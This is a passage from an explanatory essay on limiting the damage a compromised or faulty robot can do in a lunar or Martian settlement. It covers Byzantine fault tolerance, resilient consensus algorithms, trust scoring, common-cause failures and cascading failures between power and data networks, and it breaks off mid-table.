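# How to keep one compromised robot from bringing down a settlement's infrastructure

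## The settlement, the compromised robot and four ways to limit the damage

A permanent settlement on the Moon, on Mars or at a remote site on Earth would depend on robots to build it and to keep its power, air and water running. Those robots would share power lines, radio links, software and floor space with each other and with the residents, so trouble in one robot could spread. The engineering problem is to ensure that when one robot is compromised, the settlement loses little more than that robot's work.

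A *compromised robot* is one that no longer follows its operators' intentions, because an intruder has taken it over, its software is corrupt or a fault makes it act wrongly. The definition leaves out motive because closing a valve has the same effect whether the robot is malfunctioning or under an intruder's control.

### What the robots would do

Nobody has built a permanent settlement off Earth, but some plans are detailed enough to show what robots would handle. NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) describes a base near the lunar South Pole, built in three phases. The first has 21 landings and about 4,000 kg of cargo, the second has 24 landings and about 60,000 kg, and the third has 28 landings, about 150,000 kg and a continuous crew. Program head Garcia-Galan said in May 2026 that the first phase runs through 2029 and that the second includes laying out a power grid, according to the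 Washington Examiner's *NASA rolled out plans for three unmanned moon base missions*.

The schedule is already under strain. In May NASA (2026) was aiming to fly three uncrewed missions before the end of the year, the first on a Blue Origin lander. Then Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded, and NASA went looking for another launcher for that lander, as Spaceflight Now (2026), in *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers*, reported in June. The lander for the second mission, Astrobotic's Griffin, had passed its tests by late October, with launch still due in 2026, according to Gohd (2026), in *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test*. Money is still arriving. Dinner (2026), in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*, reported new contracts in November and a target of 2032 for a base that astronauts can use. (Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Moon Base Plan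 Spanning Rover to Rides* put the potential value at more than $11 billion.)

NASA wants robots to unload and move cargo, survey the ground, prepare sites, plug and unplug cables, and maintain the base while no crew is there. The early targets are modest. One is to show that a robot can unload and handle 10 kg of cargo. Astrolab and Lunar Outpost will supply the first large rovers, under contracts of $219 million and $220 million. NASA expects the rovers to carry astronauts, drive themselves, prepare terrain and move materials.

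The Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute (RETHi), a NASA-funded group of universities led by Purdue, gives maintenance more attention and tests its ideas largely in simulation. *Strategies for the design and operation of resilient extraterrestrial habitats* (Dyke, Marais and colleagues, 2021) lists robot jobs ranging from wiping dust off solar panels to swapping a burnt-out circuit board to patching a tear in the habitat's shell. It also proposes using robots as mobile sensors that go to look or listen where the fixed sensors cannot settle what is wrong. A robot with those duties has physical access to the life-support equipment and influences what everyone else believes about its condition. Dyke, in *Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute (RETHi)*, writes that people and robots both produce failures and defend against them.

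The more systems a base shares, the farther the damage from one compromised robot can spread. NASA designed the base's early elements, such as the first habitat, to be self-sufficient. It wants to move toward common systems for power, logistics, communications and navigation, which it expects to make the base more flexible, efficient and robust. Sharing does help when a part breaks, because a neighbor can fill in. But a compromised robot can also use any shared system to affect people it has never been near.

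### Why a bad robot costs more there

A radio signal takes almost three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and between six and 44 minutes to Mars and back, according to Via Satellite's *Cybersecurity in Space is Hard; In Cislunar Space, it's Really Hard* (2026). NASA's large rovers are meant to reach 10 km/h. At that speed, a rover on the Moon travels about eight meters between when a hazard comes into its camera's view and when a stop command arrives from Earth, even if the operator reacts instantly. On Mars, it travels a kilometer at the shortest delay. People on Earth can plan and review a robot's work, but a person or system on site has to stop it.

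Spare parts will be hard to get. NASA's cargo figures work out to under 200 kg per landing in the first phase and just over five tonnes in the third, for everything the base needs. Dyke and colleagues assume that a habitat must handle any problem with what it already has, because parts cannot arrive without long warning or long delay. Computers will also age in place. Via Satellite reports that equipment on and around the Moon will have to work for 10 to 15 years, whereas operators of low-orbit satellite constellations replace their hardware every few years. Mikaelian (2026), in *Enabling Reliable, Fault-Tolerant Autonomous Lunar Habitats with High-Performance Spaceflight Computing*, likewise wants computers that outlast single missions and keep working through failures.

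*Resilience Potential* (Jain, 2025) describes lunar habitats as tightly coupled systems in which faults can quickly become catastrophic. Matthew Lamanna, a former US Air Force cyber analyst, made the same point to Via Satellite. He compared the Moon with a town that loses power or water for a day and asked, "How long can you go without air?"

The communication delay between Earth and a settlement may well stop some attacks from Earth, but it doesn't hinder a compromised robot that is already inside the local network, where the delay is negligible. Christopher Stott, whose company offers data storage between Earth and the Moon, told Via Satellite that ordinary internet connections time out over such delays, which rules out attacks that work by trying passwords repeatedly.

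### An invented base

This section uses an invented settlement as its example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The settlement has three pressure zones, numbered 1 to 3, with hatches between them. Two power feeds bring in electricity. Thirty robots from two makers work there, with five of make A and five of make B in each zone. (Using two makers is plausible, since NASA has ordered its first rovers from two companies.) A *zone*, in this or any other settlement, is a part that can be cut off and keep working alone for a stated time. A room with a good hatch but no air supply of its own is a zone only for as long as the air in the room lasts.

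### Four routes from one robot to the whole base

A robot can do harm just by sending false data. In the design that Dyke and colleagues outline, sensors and diagnostic software in each subsystem send their findings to a common data store, and a command system reads the store and chooses the response. If a robot in zone 2 falsely reports falling pressure, the command system may seal the zone and use reserve air on it. If the robot reports that a leaking wall is sound, nobody comes to repair it.

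In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that when planners treat other robots as trusted sensors, one compromised robot gives an attacker a way into the rest of the fleet. They want the receiver of a claim to check who sent it, whether the sender has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. They add that even a perfect check on a robot's plan does little good if someone has falsified the information about the world that the check relies on.

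The second route is a bad command to shared equipment. A robot that connects cables or transfers water needs some authority over breakers and valves, and the equipment will carry out a harmful order from it as readily as a useful one. Power is the obvious target. NASA calls it a critical shared resource for charging rovers, housing the crew, running instruments and processing local materials, and the first-phase goal is only 5 kW, with enough storage to survive more than 120 hours of darkness. A robot that opens the wrong breaker during those hours, or keeps drawing current, takes power from everyone. Space Settlement Progress' *Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute at Purdue University releases its Impact Report* (2025) notes that a power failure can spread quickly to life support and communications. This is a *cascading failure*, in which the failure of one part makes others fail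 in turn.

An intrusion can also spread from machine to machine. All fifteen robots of make A presumably run much the same software, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one is likely to be present in the other fourteen. Researchers have already found flaws of this sort in commercial robots. The intrusion might spread through a radio message, an update server or a shared memory that several robots read. Liu and colleagues cite work in which one compromised robot passes unsafe actions on to others. Shared tools are a less obvious path. Dyke and colleagues propose tools that robots can swap, with a connection that carries electricity, compressed air and two-way data. This is a sensible way to get many uses out of few robots, but a tool that one robot puts down and another picks up could, in principle, spread the intrusion.

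The last route is physical damage or obstruction. Astrolab's rover has a mass of about 900 kg. It weighs a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, but it hits a wall just as hard at the same speed. A robot can also do harm without moving. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that make a robot freeze or repeatedly refuse to act, and they think losing a robot at a critical moment can matter as much as a dangerous movement. A robot that freezes across the hatch between zones 1 and 2 keeps the hatch from closing, so the two zones cannot be sealed off from each other.

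### Stopped, wrong or lying

Engineers distinguish two kinds of fault. In a *crash fault*, a machine stops and sends nothing more. In a *Byzantine fault*, a machine may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines. Crash faults are easier to handle because the other machines can detect the silence, wait a while in case the radio is slow, and then divide up the work. Byzantine faults are harder because the machine keeps sending messages, and those messages may be plausible.

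A false report can come from a fault or an intruder, and the other robots can't directly observe which. Dyke and colleagues use the example of an air filter in the cooling system, where an abnormal pressure drop across the filter shows that it is clogged. If a robot reports a normal drop, the filter may be clean, the robot's gauge may be stuck at a normal reading, or an intruder may have replaced the true reading with a normal one. The message can be identical in all three cases, and asking the same robot again doesn't help tell them apart. A valid signature doesn't help either, because it proves only which robot sent the message.

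Evidence from another source helps. If fixed sensors show the cooling system losing efficiency, the report of a clean filter looks doubtful. The base then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a faulty gauge or deliberate deception. Sending conflicting messages to different receivers doesn't prove malice either, because a failing transmitter can produce a signal so marginal that one receiver reads it as a one and another as a zero.

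Over a longer period, a fault looks different from an attack, because a stuck gauge is wrong all the time and an intruder can choose when to falsify readings. But the base may not have time to wait. The Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body that circulates warnings about threats, has run table-top exercises on an incident at an imagined lunar mine. According to Via Satellite, the players had to decide whether to spend scarce hours finding out if they faced a glitch or an attack, or to fix things first and investigate later. Fixing first seems right when air is at stake, but the crew still needs to find the cause eventually, because an intruder may still be there after a gauge is replaced.

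Protection against Byzantine faults covers both the broken gauge and the intruder, neither of which is covered by protection against crash faults.

### Limiting the damage

*Redundancy* means having more machines, channels or supplies than the task needs, so that some can be lost. In the invented base, either power feed can run the air circulation in all three zones, so the air keeps circulating if one feed is lost. A *replica* is one of several redundant computers that run the same service and check each other's results. Designers write *f* for the number of compromised machines that a design is meant to tolerate at one time.

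Spare machines are of little use if they all fail together. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause, such as the same software, power feed or password. The usual answer is *diversity*, which means making redundant parts different so that one flaw does not defeat them all. A flaw in make A can cause fifteen robots to fail at once, far more than a design with *f* = 1 can tolerate, but the five robots of make B in each zone can still carry on with the urgent work. If all thirty robots were the same make, the flaw would affect every one of them. Redundant parts can also be less diverse than they look. Liu and colleagues note that an AI system that judges another's plans may share its weaknesses if both use the same model or the same source of information. Two makes of robot also need two sets of spare parts, at a base where every kilogram has to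 come by rocket.

*Isolation* means using barriers in networks, software, power lines or walls to confine a fault or an intruder to one part of the system. If the crew suspects a robot in zone 2, it can cut that zone's data links and shut its hatches, so that none of the ten robots inside can send a command to zone 1 or roll into it. But the crew also can't bring in a healthy robot from a neighboring zone while zone 2 is sealed. Because isolation reduces some of the benefits of redundancy, a designer has to decide which connections can open quickly and who is allowed to open them.

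Some losses will happen anyway. *Graceful degradation* means losing functions in a planned order, the least important first, instead of all at once. When one of the invented base's feeds fails, it might stop processing lunar soil, then stop charging the rovers, then turn off the laboratory, while keeping the air circulating throughout. Mikaelian lists graceful degradation among the things survival on the Moon will depend on. The order needs to be fixed in advance, because a robot that can change it can make air circulation the first function to be shut off.

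*Failing securely* means going, when something breaks or trust is lost, into a state that gives an attacker no new power and endangers nobody. A robot carrying an oxygen tank through zone 3 loses contact with any controller whose identity it can verify. It sets the tank down clear of the hatch, stops, and ignores orders from strangers. (A related measure, *proactive recovery*, restores each computer to a clean state on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion.)

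The two halves of that definition can conflict. Suppose the electric lock on the hatch between zones 2 and 3 loses power. If the lock opens, people in zone 2 can escape a fire, but a compromised robot there can follow them. If it stays shut, both the robot and the people are trapped. Neither setting is both safe and secure in every case. A mechanical handle that people can work and robots can't would avoid the problem, but RETHi's engineers want equipment to be "robot-friendly", with controls that need only one hand and a simple grip. They have good reason, since robots will have to run the settlement when it is empty. Designers therefore have to decide for each hatch whether all robots or none can work the handle.

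### Where the evidence comes from

There is no settlement to observe, so most of the evidence on these choices comes from elsewhere. It includes mathematical proofs about how many bad machines a group can tolerate, simulations of damaged habitats, laboratory experiments with small groups of robots, and exercises in which hired attackers target industrial control systems. It also includes the long operating record of redundant computers on spacecraft, and incidents involving robot fleets in factories, in warehouses and on streets.

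Each of these lacks something that a settlement would have. Spacecraft work in the right environment, but few have had many robots moving around inside. Fleets on Earth have many robots, but they also have technicians who can walk over and unplug one. Research on attacks is uneven too. Of the 61 records of defenses that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, only two covered the networks and connecting software between robots and the services they use. They also found little work on trust between robots. They caution that such counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, not how often attacks happen. A proof is as valid on the Moon as on Earth, provided its assumptions hold there. With thirty robots of only two makes, the assumption to watch is that machines go wrong independently of one another.

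## What theory says about outvoting a compromised machine

In the invented base, no single computer should decide when the breakers on the two power feeds open, because an intruder in it could stop the air circulation in all three zones. Several controllers can vote on the decision instead. With three controllers, the two sound ones can outvote a compromised one, but three are too few if the compromised controller can tell the other two different things.

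### Why three controllers are not enough

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the difficulty through a story about generals around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. A good procedure must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

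The base has three controllers, A, B and C. A reads the load on a feed and sends "open" or "hold" to B and C, which then compare what they received.

Suppose A is sound and sends "open" to B and C. C is compromised and tells B that A's order was "hold". B now has an "open" directly from A and a "hold" relayed by C. Since A is sound, B has to open the breaker.

Now suppose that A is compromised. It sends "open" to B and "hold" to C, and C truthfully tells B that it received "hold". B has the same two messages as before, so it must again open. But C has a "hold" directly from A and an "open" relayed by B, so by the same reasoning it must hold. The two sound controllers now give opposite orders about one breaker. Further rounds of messages don't help as long as the compromised controller lies consistently.

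Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They had published a rigorous proof two years earlier. They also show that requiring only rough agreement doesn't help. Three generals still can't cope with one traitor if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

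Engineers do build systems that act when two out of three computers agree. These systems work if all three computers start from the same input and something outside them counts the results, such as a breaker that moves only when two of its three control wires are live. The same input is hard to guarantee, because each reading comes from one physical device, and a bad device can give different values to different computers. To check that they all received the same value, the computers have to communicate with each other, which brings back the problem of the three generals.

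### From three to 3f + 1, and more for repairs

A fourth controller, D, solves the problem if only one machine is compromised. A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D is compromised and A orders "open", B has "open" from A, "open" from C and something arbitrary from D, so B chooses "open", and so does C. If A is compromised, it may send "open" to two controllers and "hold" to the third, but B, C and D exchange those values accurately and end up with the same three. They therefore send the breaker the same order, though it may be a bad one.

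The general rule is that withstanding *f* compromised machines takes at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total. Six controllers, for example, can't withstand two compromised ones. If some method let them, three computers could use it by each running the programs of two controllers. One compromised computer would corrupt only two of the six programs, which the method could withstand. Three computers could therefore withstand one compromised machine, which we know is impossible. The same argument works for any *f*.

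The number of messages in the original procedure grows quickly. Its last round takes six messages with four controllers and *f* = 1, and 120 with seven controllers and *f* = 2. Practical systems use protocols that send fewer messages, but they need at least as many machines.

A permanent base also has to take its controllers offline in turn for proactive recovery. A system that must withstand *f* intrusions while *k* replicas are recovering needs 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 replicas, according to *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019).

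Let *n* be the number of replicas, of which *f* are compromised and *k* are offline for recovery. The compromised replicas may refuse to answer, so the system has to be able to act on *n* − *f* − *k* votes. It must also prevent one group of that size from approving "open" while another approves "hold". Any two such groups share at least 2(*n* − *f* − *k*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* − 2*k* members. If one of the shared members is sound, the groups can't approve conflicting actions, because a sound replica won't vote both ways. Up to *f* of the shared members may be compromised, so there must be at least *f* + 1 of them, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 2*k* + 1. If nothing is recovering, the minimum is 3*f* + 1 again. Each recovering replica raises it by two because its absence makes both groups smaller.

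For the controllers of the base's power breakers, the numbers are:

| Compromised at one time (*f*) | Recovering at one time (*k*) | Controllers | Votes for a decision | Least overlap of two deciding groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Five controllers are too few when *f* = 1 and one controller is recovering. Three votes would have to be enough for a decision, and two groups of three out of five may have only the compromised controller in common.

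These numbers assume that the controllers can reach one another, and isolation can cut them off. If the base has four controllers in three zones, some zone contains at least two of them. Sealing that zone leaves at most two outside, which is too few to decide anything. With six controllers, two per zone, sealing a zone leaves four, which is just enough only while all four are sound and running. To seal any one zone and still withstand a compromised controller elsewhere, the designer can treat the controllers in the sealed zone as offline. With *m* controllers per zone, the formula requires 3*m* ≥ 3 + 2*m* + 1, so each zone needs at least four controllers and the base needs at least twelve. This is a lot of hardware, but the four controllers in the sealed zone are enough to run that zone's breakers by themselves.

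Lamport and colleagues' proofs assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message gets noticed. They suggest fixed lines between the computers, so that one computer can't impersonate another. Detecting a missing message requires a known limit on delay and clocks that agree to within a known error. A broken line is indistinguishable from a broken computer, so *f* has to count faulty cables as well as faulty controllers. Breaker controllers with a dedicated cable between each pair can come close to meeting these assumptions, but rovers that talk by radio from behind a ridge can't.

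### What signatures change

The three-controller problem arises because B can't check C's account of what A ordered. A digital signature, a piece of data that only the sender can produce and anyone can verify, lets B check it. Suppose A is compromised again and sends a signed "open" to B and a signed "hold" to C. When B and C exchange these messages, both hold two contradictory orders with A's signature on them. Both then know that A is compromised and apply the same rule for that case, such as leaving the breaker alone, so three controllers are enough. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, the sound machines can agree no matter how many of the others are compromised.

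The saving depends on deadlines, because B has to know when to stop waiting for further signed messages. If messages may be late by an unknown amount, B can't tell a silent controller from a slow one, and the counting argument above still applies. Signatures don't weaken that argument, because a compromised replica can sign two contradictory votes with its own key, and the breaker may have moved before anybody compares them. This is why Spire, the power-grid control system that Babay and colleagues built, still uses the larger numbers of replicas even though it authenticates its messages.

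An intruder that has recorded a valid signed "open" on Monday can also resend it on Thursday, when opening the breaker would do harm. To prevent this, Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each message so that no message is ever signed twice.

Signatures must be stronger against a deliberate attacker than against a malfunction. If a controller is merely broken, it is enough to multiply the message by a secret odd number and keep the last digits, because a malfunctioning machine would produce the right result only by luck. Designing a signature that holds up against a person trying to disrupt the system is a problem in cryptography.

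That matters more than it did a year ago. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether any signature scheme is affected. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

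A base that launches with post-quantum signatures will be better off, but those signatures may still be broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no systems in production. Still, lunar computers are supposed to work for 10 to 15 years, and it would be rash to assume that every signature scheme of 2026 will last that long, so the controllers need a way to change schemes after installation. It would also be sensible to have four controllers on dedicated cables, even where three with signatures would do. If somebody learns to forge the signatures, the four can still withstand one compromised controller, because each can identify a message's sender by the cable it arrives on.

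Neither extra machines nor signatures make a report true. If a robot falsely reports that pressure is falling in zone 2, all four controllers can agree on the false figure. Lamport and colleagues say that their procedures guarantee only that the computers use the same input, and they recommend reading important inputs from several separate devices. The base's robots could be those devices if they have a way to combine their readings.

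### Robots that hear only their neighbors

Controllers in cabinets can all be cabled to one another, but thirty moving robots can't, and many will hear only the robots nearby. They may still need to agree on a number, such as the air pressure in a zone or a common speed for a convoy. The usual method is repeated averaging, in which each robot replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbors' values. This works well when no robot is compromised, but a single robot that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others to that value.

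LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyze a simple repair called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). At each step a robot does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbors.
2. It discards the *f* largest of those that are greater than its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than *f*. It does the same with the smallest values that are less than its own.
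3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left. Equal weights will do.

The robot doesn't need a map of the network or have to work out which neighbor is compromised. It only needs an upper limit, *f*, on how many of its neighbors may be compromised. A false value higher than every sound robot's value is always among the *f* largest, so the robot discards it. Likewise, a false value lower than all of theirs is among the *f* smallest and is also discarded. The sound robots' values therefore always stay within the range they started in.

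W-MSR succeeds in the following case. Five robots in zone 1 can all hear one another, and *f* is 1. Four are sound and read the pressure as 98, 100, 102 and 104 kilopascals. The fifth tries to split the group by sending 0 to the two robots with low readings and 200 to the two with high ones. Plain averaging would put the low pair at 80.8 and the high pair at 120.8 after one step. Under W-MSR, the robot at 98 discards the 0 and the 104 and averages 98, 100 and 102, which gives 100. The robot at 100 discards the same two values and stays at 100. The robots at 102 and 104 both discard the 200 and the 98 and arrive at 102. The gap between the highest and lowest sound values shrinks from 6 to 2. If the fifth robot keeps sending the same values, the gap falls to about 0.67 and then 0.22 over the next two steps, and the sound robots converge on 101.

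Discarding extreme values can keep robots from agreeing even when none is compromised. Suppose there are three robots in zone 1 and three in zone 2, and each hears the other two in its zone and, through the wall, one partner in the other zone. The robots in zone 1 start at 98 and those in zone 2 at 104. Each robot in zone 1 hears 98, 98 and 104, discards the 104 as the most extreme value, averages the rest and stays at 98. The robots in zone 2 discard the 98 and stay at 104, so the values never change.

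*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) presents this failure to show that connectivity, the usual measure of a good network, is the wrong measure here. The six-robot network is well connected, since splitting it would require losing three robots, but no robot receives enough input from outside its own group to change its decision.

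The right measure is *r-robustness*. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two groups of robots with no member in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least *r* neighbors outside that group. In the six-robot network, every robot has only one neighbor in the other zone, so the network is only 1-robust. W-MSR is certain to work if the network is (2*f* + 1)-robust and no sound robot has more than *f* compromised neighbors. This is because a robot with 2*f* + 1 neighbors outside its group has at least *f* + 1 sound ones among them, and it can't discard all of their values if those values are all above or all below its own.

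For *f* = 1, then, a designer wants a 3-robust network. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a network of *n* robots can be at most *n*/2-robust, rounded up, and that one in which everybody hears everybody reaches this limit. That makes five the smallest 3-robust network. (If the limit *f* applies to the whole network, and compromised robots may tell different neighbors different things, the exact condition for robots that all hear one another works out at 3*f* + 1. Four would then do, just as with the breaker controllers.)

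Larger networks don't need a link between every pair of robots. An *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust when a new robot is added with links to any *r* existing members. The base's thirty robots could therefore be connected with 10 links among the first five and three more for each of the other 25, for a total of 85 links instead of 435. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) addresses the harder problem of achieving the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

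Checking whether a network that formed by itself is robust is much harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so in practice no known method is fast for every network. Checking every pair of groups among thirty robots would mean examining about 100 trillion pairs, and the robots would move before the check finished. They also find that in several common kinds of random network, good connectivity and good robustness tend to occur together. I doubt that this helps a habitat much, because walls and hatches produce the pattern that fails, with many links inside each room and few between rooms.

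Movement itself is less of a problem. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of fourteen nodes with one compromised node, and in nine steps out of ten they removed about half of the links at random. The uncompromised nodes still agreed, but more slowly.

A more serious limitation for life support is that W-MSR only suits quantities that all sound robots measure as roughly the same, and for which any value within their range is acceptable. If one robot near a crack reads 60 kilopascals while its neighbors read 101, they will discard its reading as extreme, even though it is the one that reveals the leak. An alarm needs a different rule, such as sending a second robot to look. Even when the readings agree, a compromised robot keeps some influence. In the same simulation, it could steer the group to any value within the range of the sound nodes' starting values by choosing that value and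 holding it, though this hardly matters when the readings are between 98 and 104.

### Weighing neighbors by trust

A robot can try to work out which neighbors to trust instead of discarding extreme values. It can give less weight to neighbors whose values look too different, but this again penalizes a robot that is the only one to observe a real event. The settlement can also secure a few robots so well that the rest can rely on them, though that may be expensive. Neighbors can also relay each other's messages so that each robot can check what others have sent.

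Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, use evidence from the radio signal, such as the angle at which it arrives. If a message is labeled as coming from a robot ahead but its signal arrives from behind, something is wrong, whatever the message contains. Each message gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score above one half suggests that the sender is legitimate. The receiver subtracts one half from each score and keeps a running total of the results for each neighbor. It trusts the neighbor as long as the total isn't negative.

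Single scores are unreliable, so a robot will make mistakes at first. In an earlier method, the robots therefore collect scores for a fixed period before they start averaging. Ballotta and colleagues let them start at once but cautiously. Each robot's new value is a mixture of its own *starting* value, with weight λ, and the average over itself and its trusted neighbors, with weight 1 − λ. λ starts close to 1, so the neighbors hardly count, and shrinks toward zero as the evidence builds up.

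They prove that the legitimate robots will eventually agree if the scores are right on average and the legitimate robots' own network would support agreement without the attackers. The result doesn't require the network to be *r*-robust or the number of compromised robots to be limited. If λ shrinks slowly, the robots take a long time to agree but end up close to the value they would have reached without attackers. Shrinking λ quickly leads to faster agreement on a worse value.

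In the simulated test, two convoys of ten vehicles each had to settle on a common speed while ten malicious vehicles kept sending the highest speed allowed, 40. Every legitimate vehicle had two legitimate neighbors and two malicious ones, so W-MSR would not have worked. About 40 percent of the scores for malicious vehicles wrongly marked them as legitimate, and about 35 percent of the scores for legitimate vehicles were also wrong. With a waiting period of 200 steps, the earlier method ended on average 0.14 from the ideal speed, and the new one, tuned to fail about as often, ended 0.027 from it. In the runs that failed, the earlier method ended 4.1 from the ideal speed and the new one 0.58. When the waiting period was too short for the vehicles to tell which neighbors were legitimate, the earlier method almost always failed.

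With scores this noisy, the paper's formula requires about 450 messages to guarantee a less than 1 percent chance of still trusting a given malicious neighbor. The formula is conservative, so the real number is probably lower. At ten messages a second, 450 messages take 45 seconds, which is fine for agreeing on a map but slow for stopping a rover.

All of this was simulated with perfect radio links, and somebody has to choose in advance how fast λ shrinks. My main doubt about using it in a settlement is that the scores are good at exposing a sender that pretends to be another robot, or several, but may miss a robot whose own software has been compromised. The proof assumes that no robot can manipulate the scores on its own messages. A rover with an intruder in its software still transmits from its own antenna, at its own position, under its own name. Its signal arrives at the expected angle,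 so the scores may well count in its favor. Against that kind of compromised robot, discarding extreme values is cruder but probably safer, as long as the network has enough links.

### When failures are not independent

Everything so far takes *f* as given. Choosing *f* = 1 is reasonable only if two machines are unlikely to go wrong together, but in redundant systems this is often more likely than expected.

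If three units each have a probability of 0.01 of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the probability of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Reliability engineers correct this figure with the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a shared cause that disables every unit at once. If β is 0.1, the shared cause occurs with probability 0.001, and each unit fails by itself with probability 0.009. The probability of losing all three is then about 0.001 + 0.009³, or 0.0010007, which is about a thousand times the first figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth unit would make practically no difference.

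The same thing happens to the voting controllers. Four controllers with *f* = 1 are defeated when at least two fail. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about 0.0006, and using seven controllers with *f* = 2 reduces the probability of defeat to about 0.00003. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the figures are about 0.0015 for four controllers and 0.0010 for seven, so the three extra controllers add little protection. The money would be better spent on reducing β, for example by giving the controllers separate power supplies or different software.

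The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only some of the units. It also depends on β, which is hard to estimate for equipment that nobody has yet operated on the Moon. But rockets and spacecraft have lost redundant computers to a single cause.

A β of 0.1 may be a fair guess for failures caused by worn parts and dust, but it is far too optimistic for a deliberate attack on identical software. Breaking into the first controller may take an intruder months, but the same method then opens the second in minutes because it has the same flaw. Once one controller has been compromised, the probability that the others can be is close to one. If β is 1, the probability of losing all three units is 0.01, the same as for a single unit. Babay and colleagues conclude that replication is not effective if all the replicas are identical. An intruder can also stay hidden in one controller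 until it has taken over a second, and only then start sending false data.

The voting needs enough diversity that no single flaw can affect more than *f* replicas. Since there are at least 3*f* + 1 replicas, they must be of at least four different kinds, whatever *f* is. The base has robots of two makes. If its four breaker controllers came from the same two makers, two from each, one flaw would compromise two of them and defeat a design for *f* = 1. Buying seven or ten controllers from two makers wouldn't solve this.

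A settlement would probably struggle to find four independent makers of lunar breaker controllers. Spire gets some diversity more easily, by using a compiler that randomly rearranges each copy of the program so that one exploit is unlikely to work on two copies. This helps against attacks that depend on how the program is laid out in memory, but not against errors in the program's logic, which every copy shares, or a stolen password that all the controllers accept. Babay and colleagues also warn that a known vulnerability in the operating system can let an attacker take over all the replicas at once.

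They also expect a patient attacker to find enough different exploits eventually, which is the reason for proactive recovery. If the base restores its six controllers in turn, one every hour, each gets cleaned every six hours, and the intruder has to hold two at the same time within that period. Each restored controller should get a newly rearranged copy of the program. Otherwise the intruder can get back in with the same exploit.

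### What a vote cannot stop

The traitors in the Byzantine generals problem can do harm only by sending false messages, but a compromised robot can also do physical harm with its wheels and arms. If 29 robots agree that the thirtieth, a 900 kg rover, is compromised, they can ignore its reports and refuse its requests. The rover can still drive, because its own computer controls its motors and its own battery powers them.

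A vote can restrain equipment that is built to wait for it. If a breaker moves only when enough controllers agree, an intruder who has compromised one controller can't move it. In principle, a designer could do the same for a robot's motors, with a switch that cuts their power unless a steady signal from several controllers holds it closed. The switch must be out of reach of both the robot's software and its arm. An ordinary radio fault that interrupts the signal will also stop the robot, possibly in a hatchway.

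A robot can also undermine the vote by physical force. The proofs count each controller as one machine that may fail, regardless of where it stands. If two of the base's four breaker controllers share a cabinet, a single rover that drives into it causes two failures, and the remaining two controllers can't make a decision. Cutting a bundle of cables that serves two controllers has the same effect. Designing for *f* = 1 therefore protects against one compromised robot only if the controllers and their cables are far enough apart, or behind strong enough walls, that no single robot can reach two of them.

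## What theory says about the spread of failure and the value of separation

Placing two controller cabinets far apart can keep a rover from ramming both, but one may still stop if it needs something the wrecked one supplied. Failure can also spread through extra load, when working equipment takes over for failed equipment, or through malicious software that one robot passes to another. Theorists have modeled all three kinds of spread. Cutting links slows malicious software but can make overloads worse. Researchers disagree about the effect of cutting links when power and data equipment depend on each other.

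### When two networks need each other

Computers need electricity, and much power equipment needs computers to control it. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence as two networks in which every node has a partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network.

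A small example shows how a failure spreads. Suppose a base has six power cabinets and six data relays. Each relay draws power from the cabinet with the same number, and that cabinet gets its orders through the relay. Power cables connect cabinets 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 3–5 and 5–6. Data links connect relays 3–1, 1–4, 4–6, 6–5 and 5–2. A compromised rover drives into cabinet 2.

| Step | What stops | Why | Pairs still working |
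|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cabinets 2 and 1 | The rover wrecked cabinet 2, and cabinet 1's only cable ran to it | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
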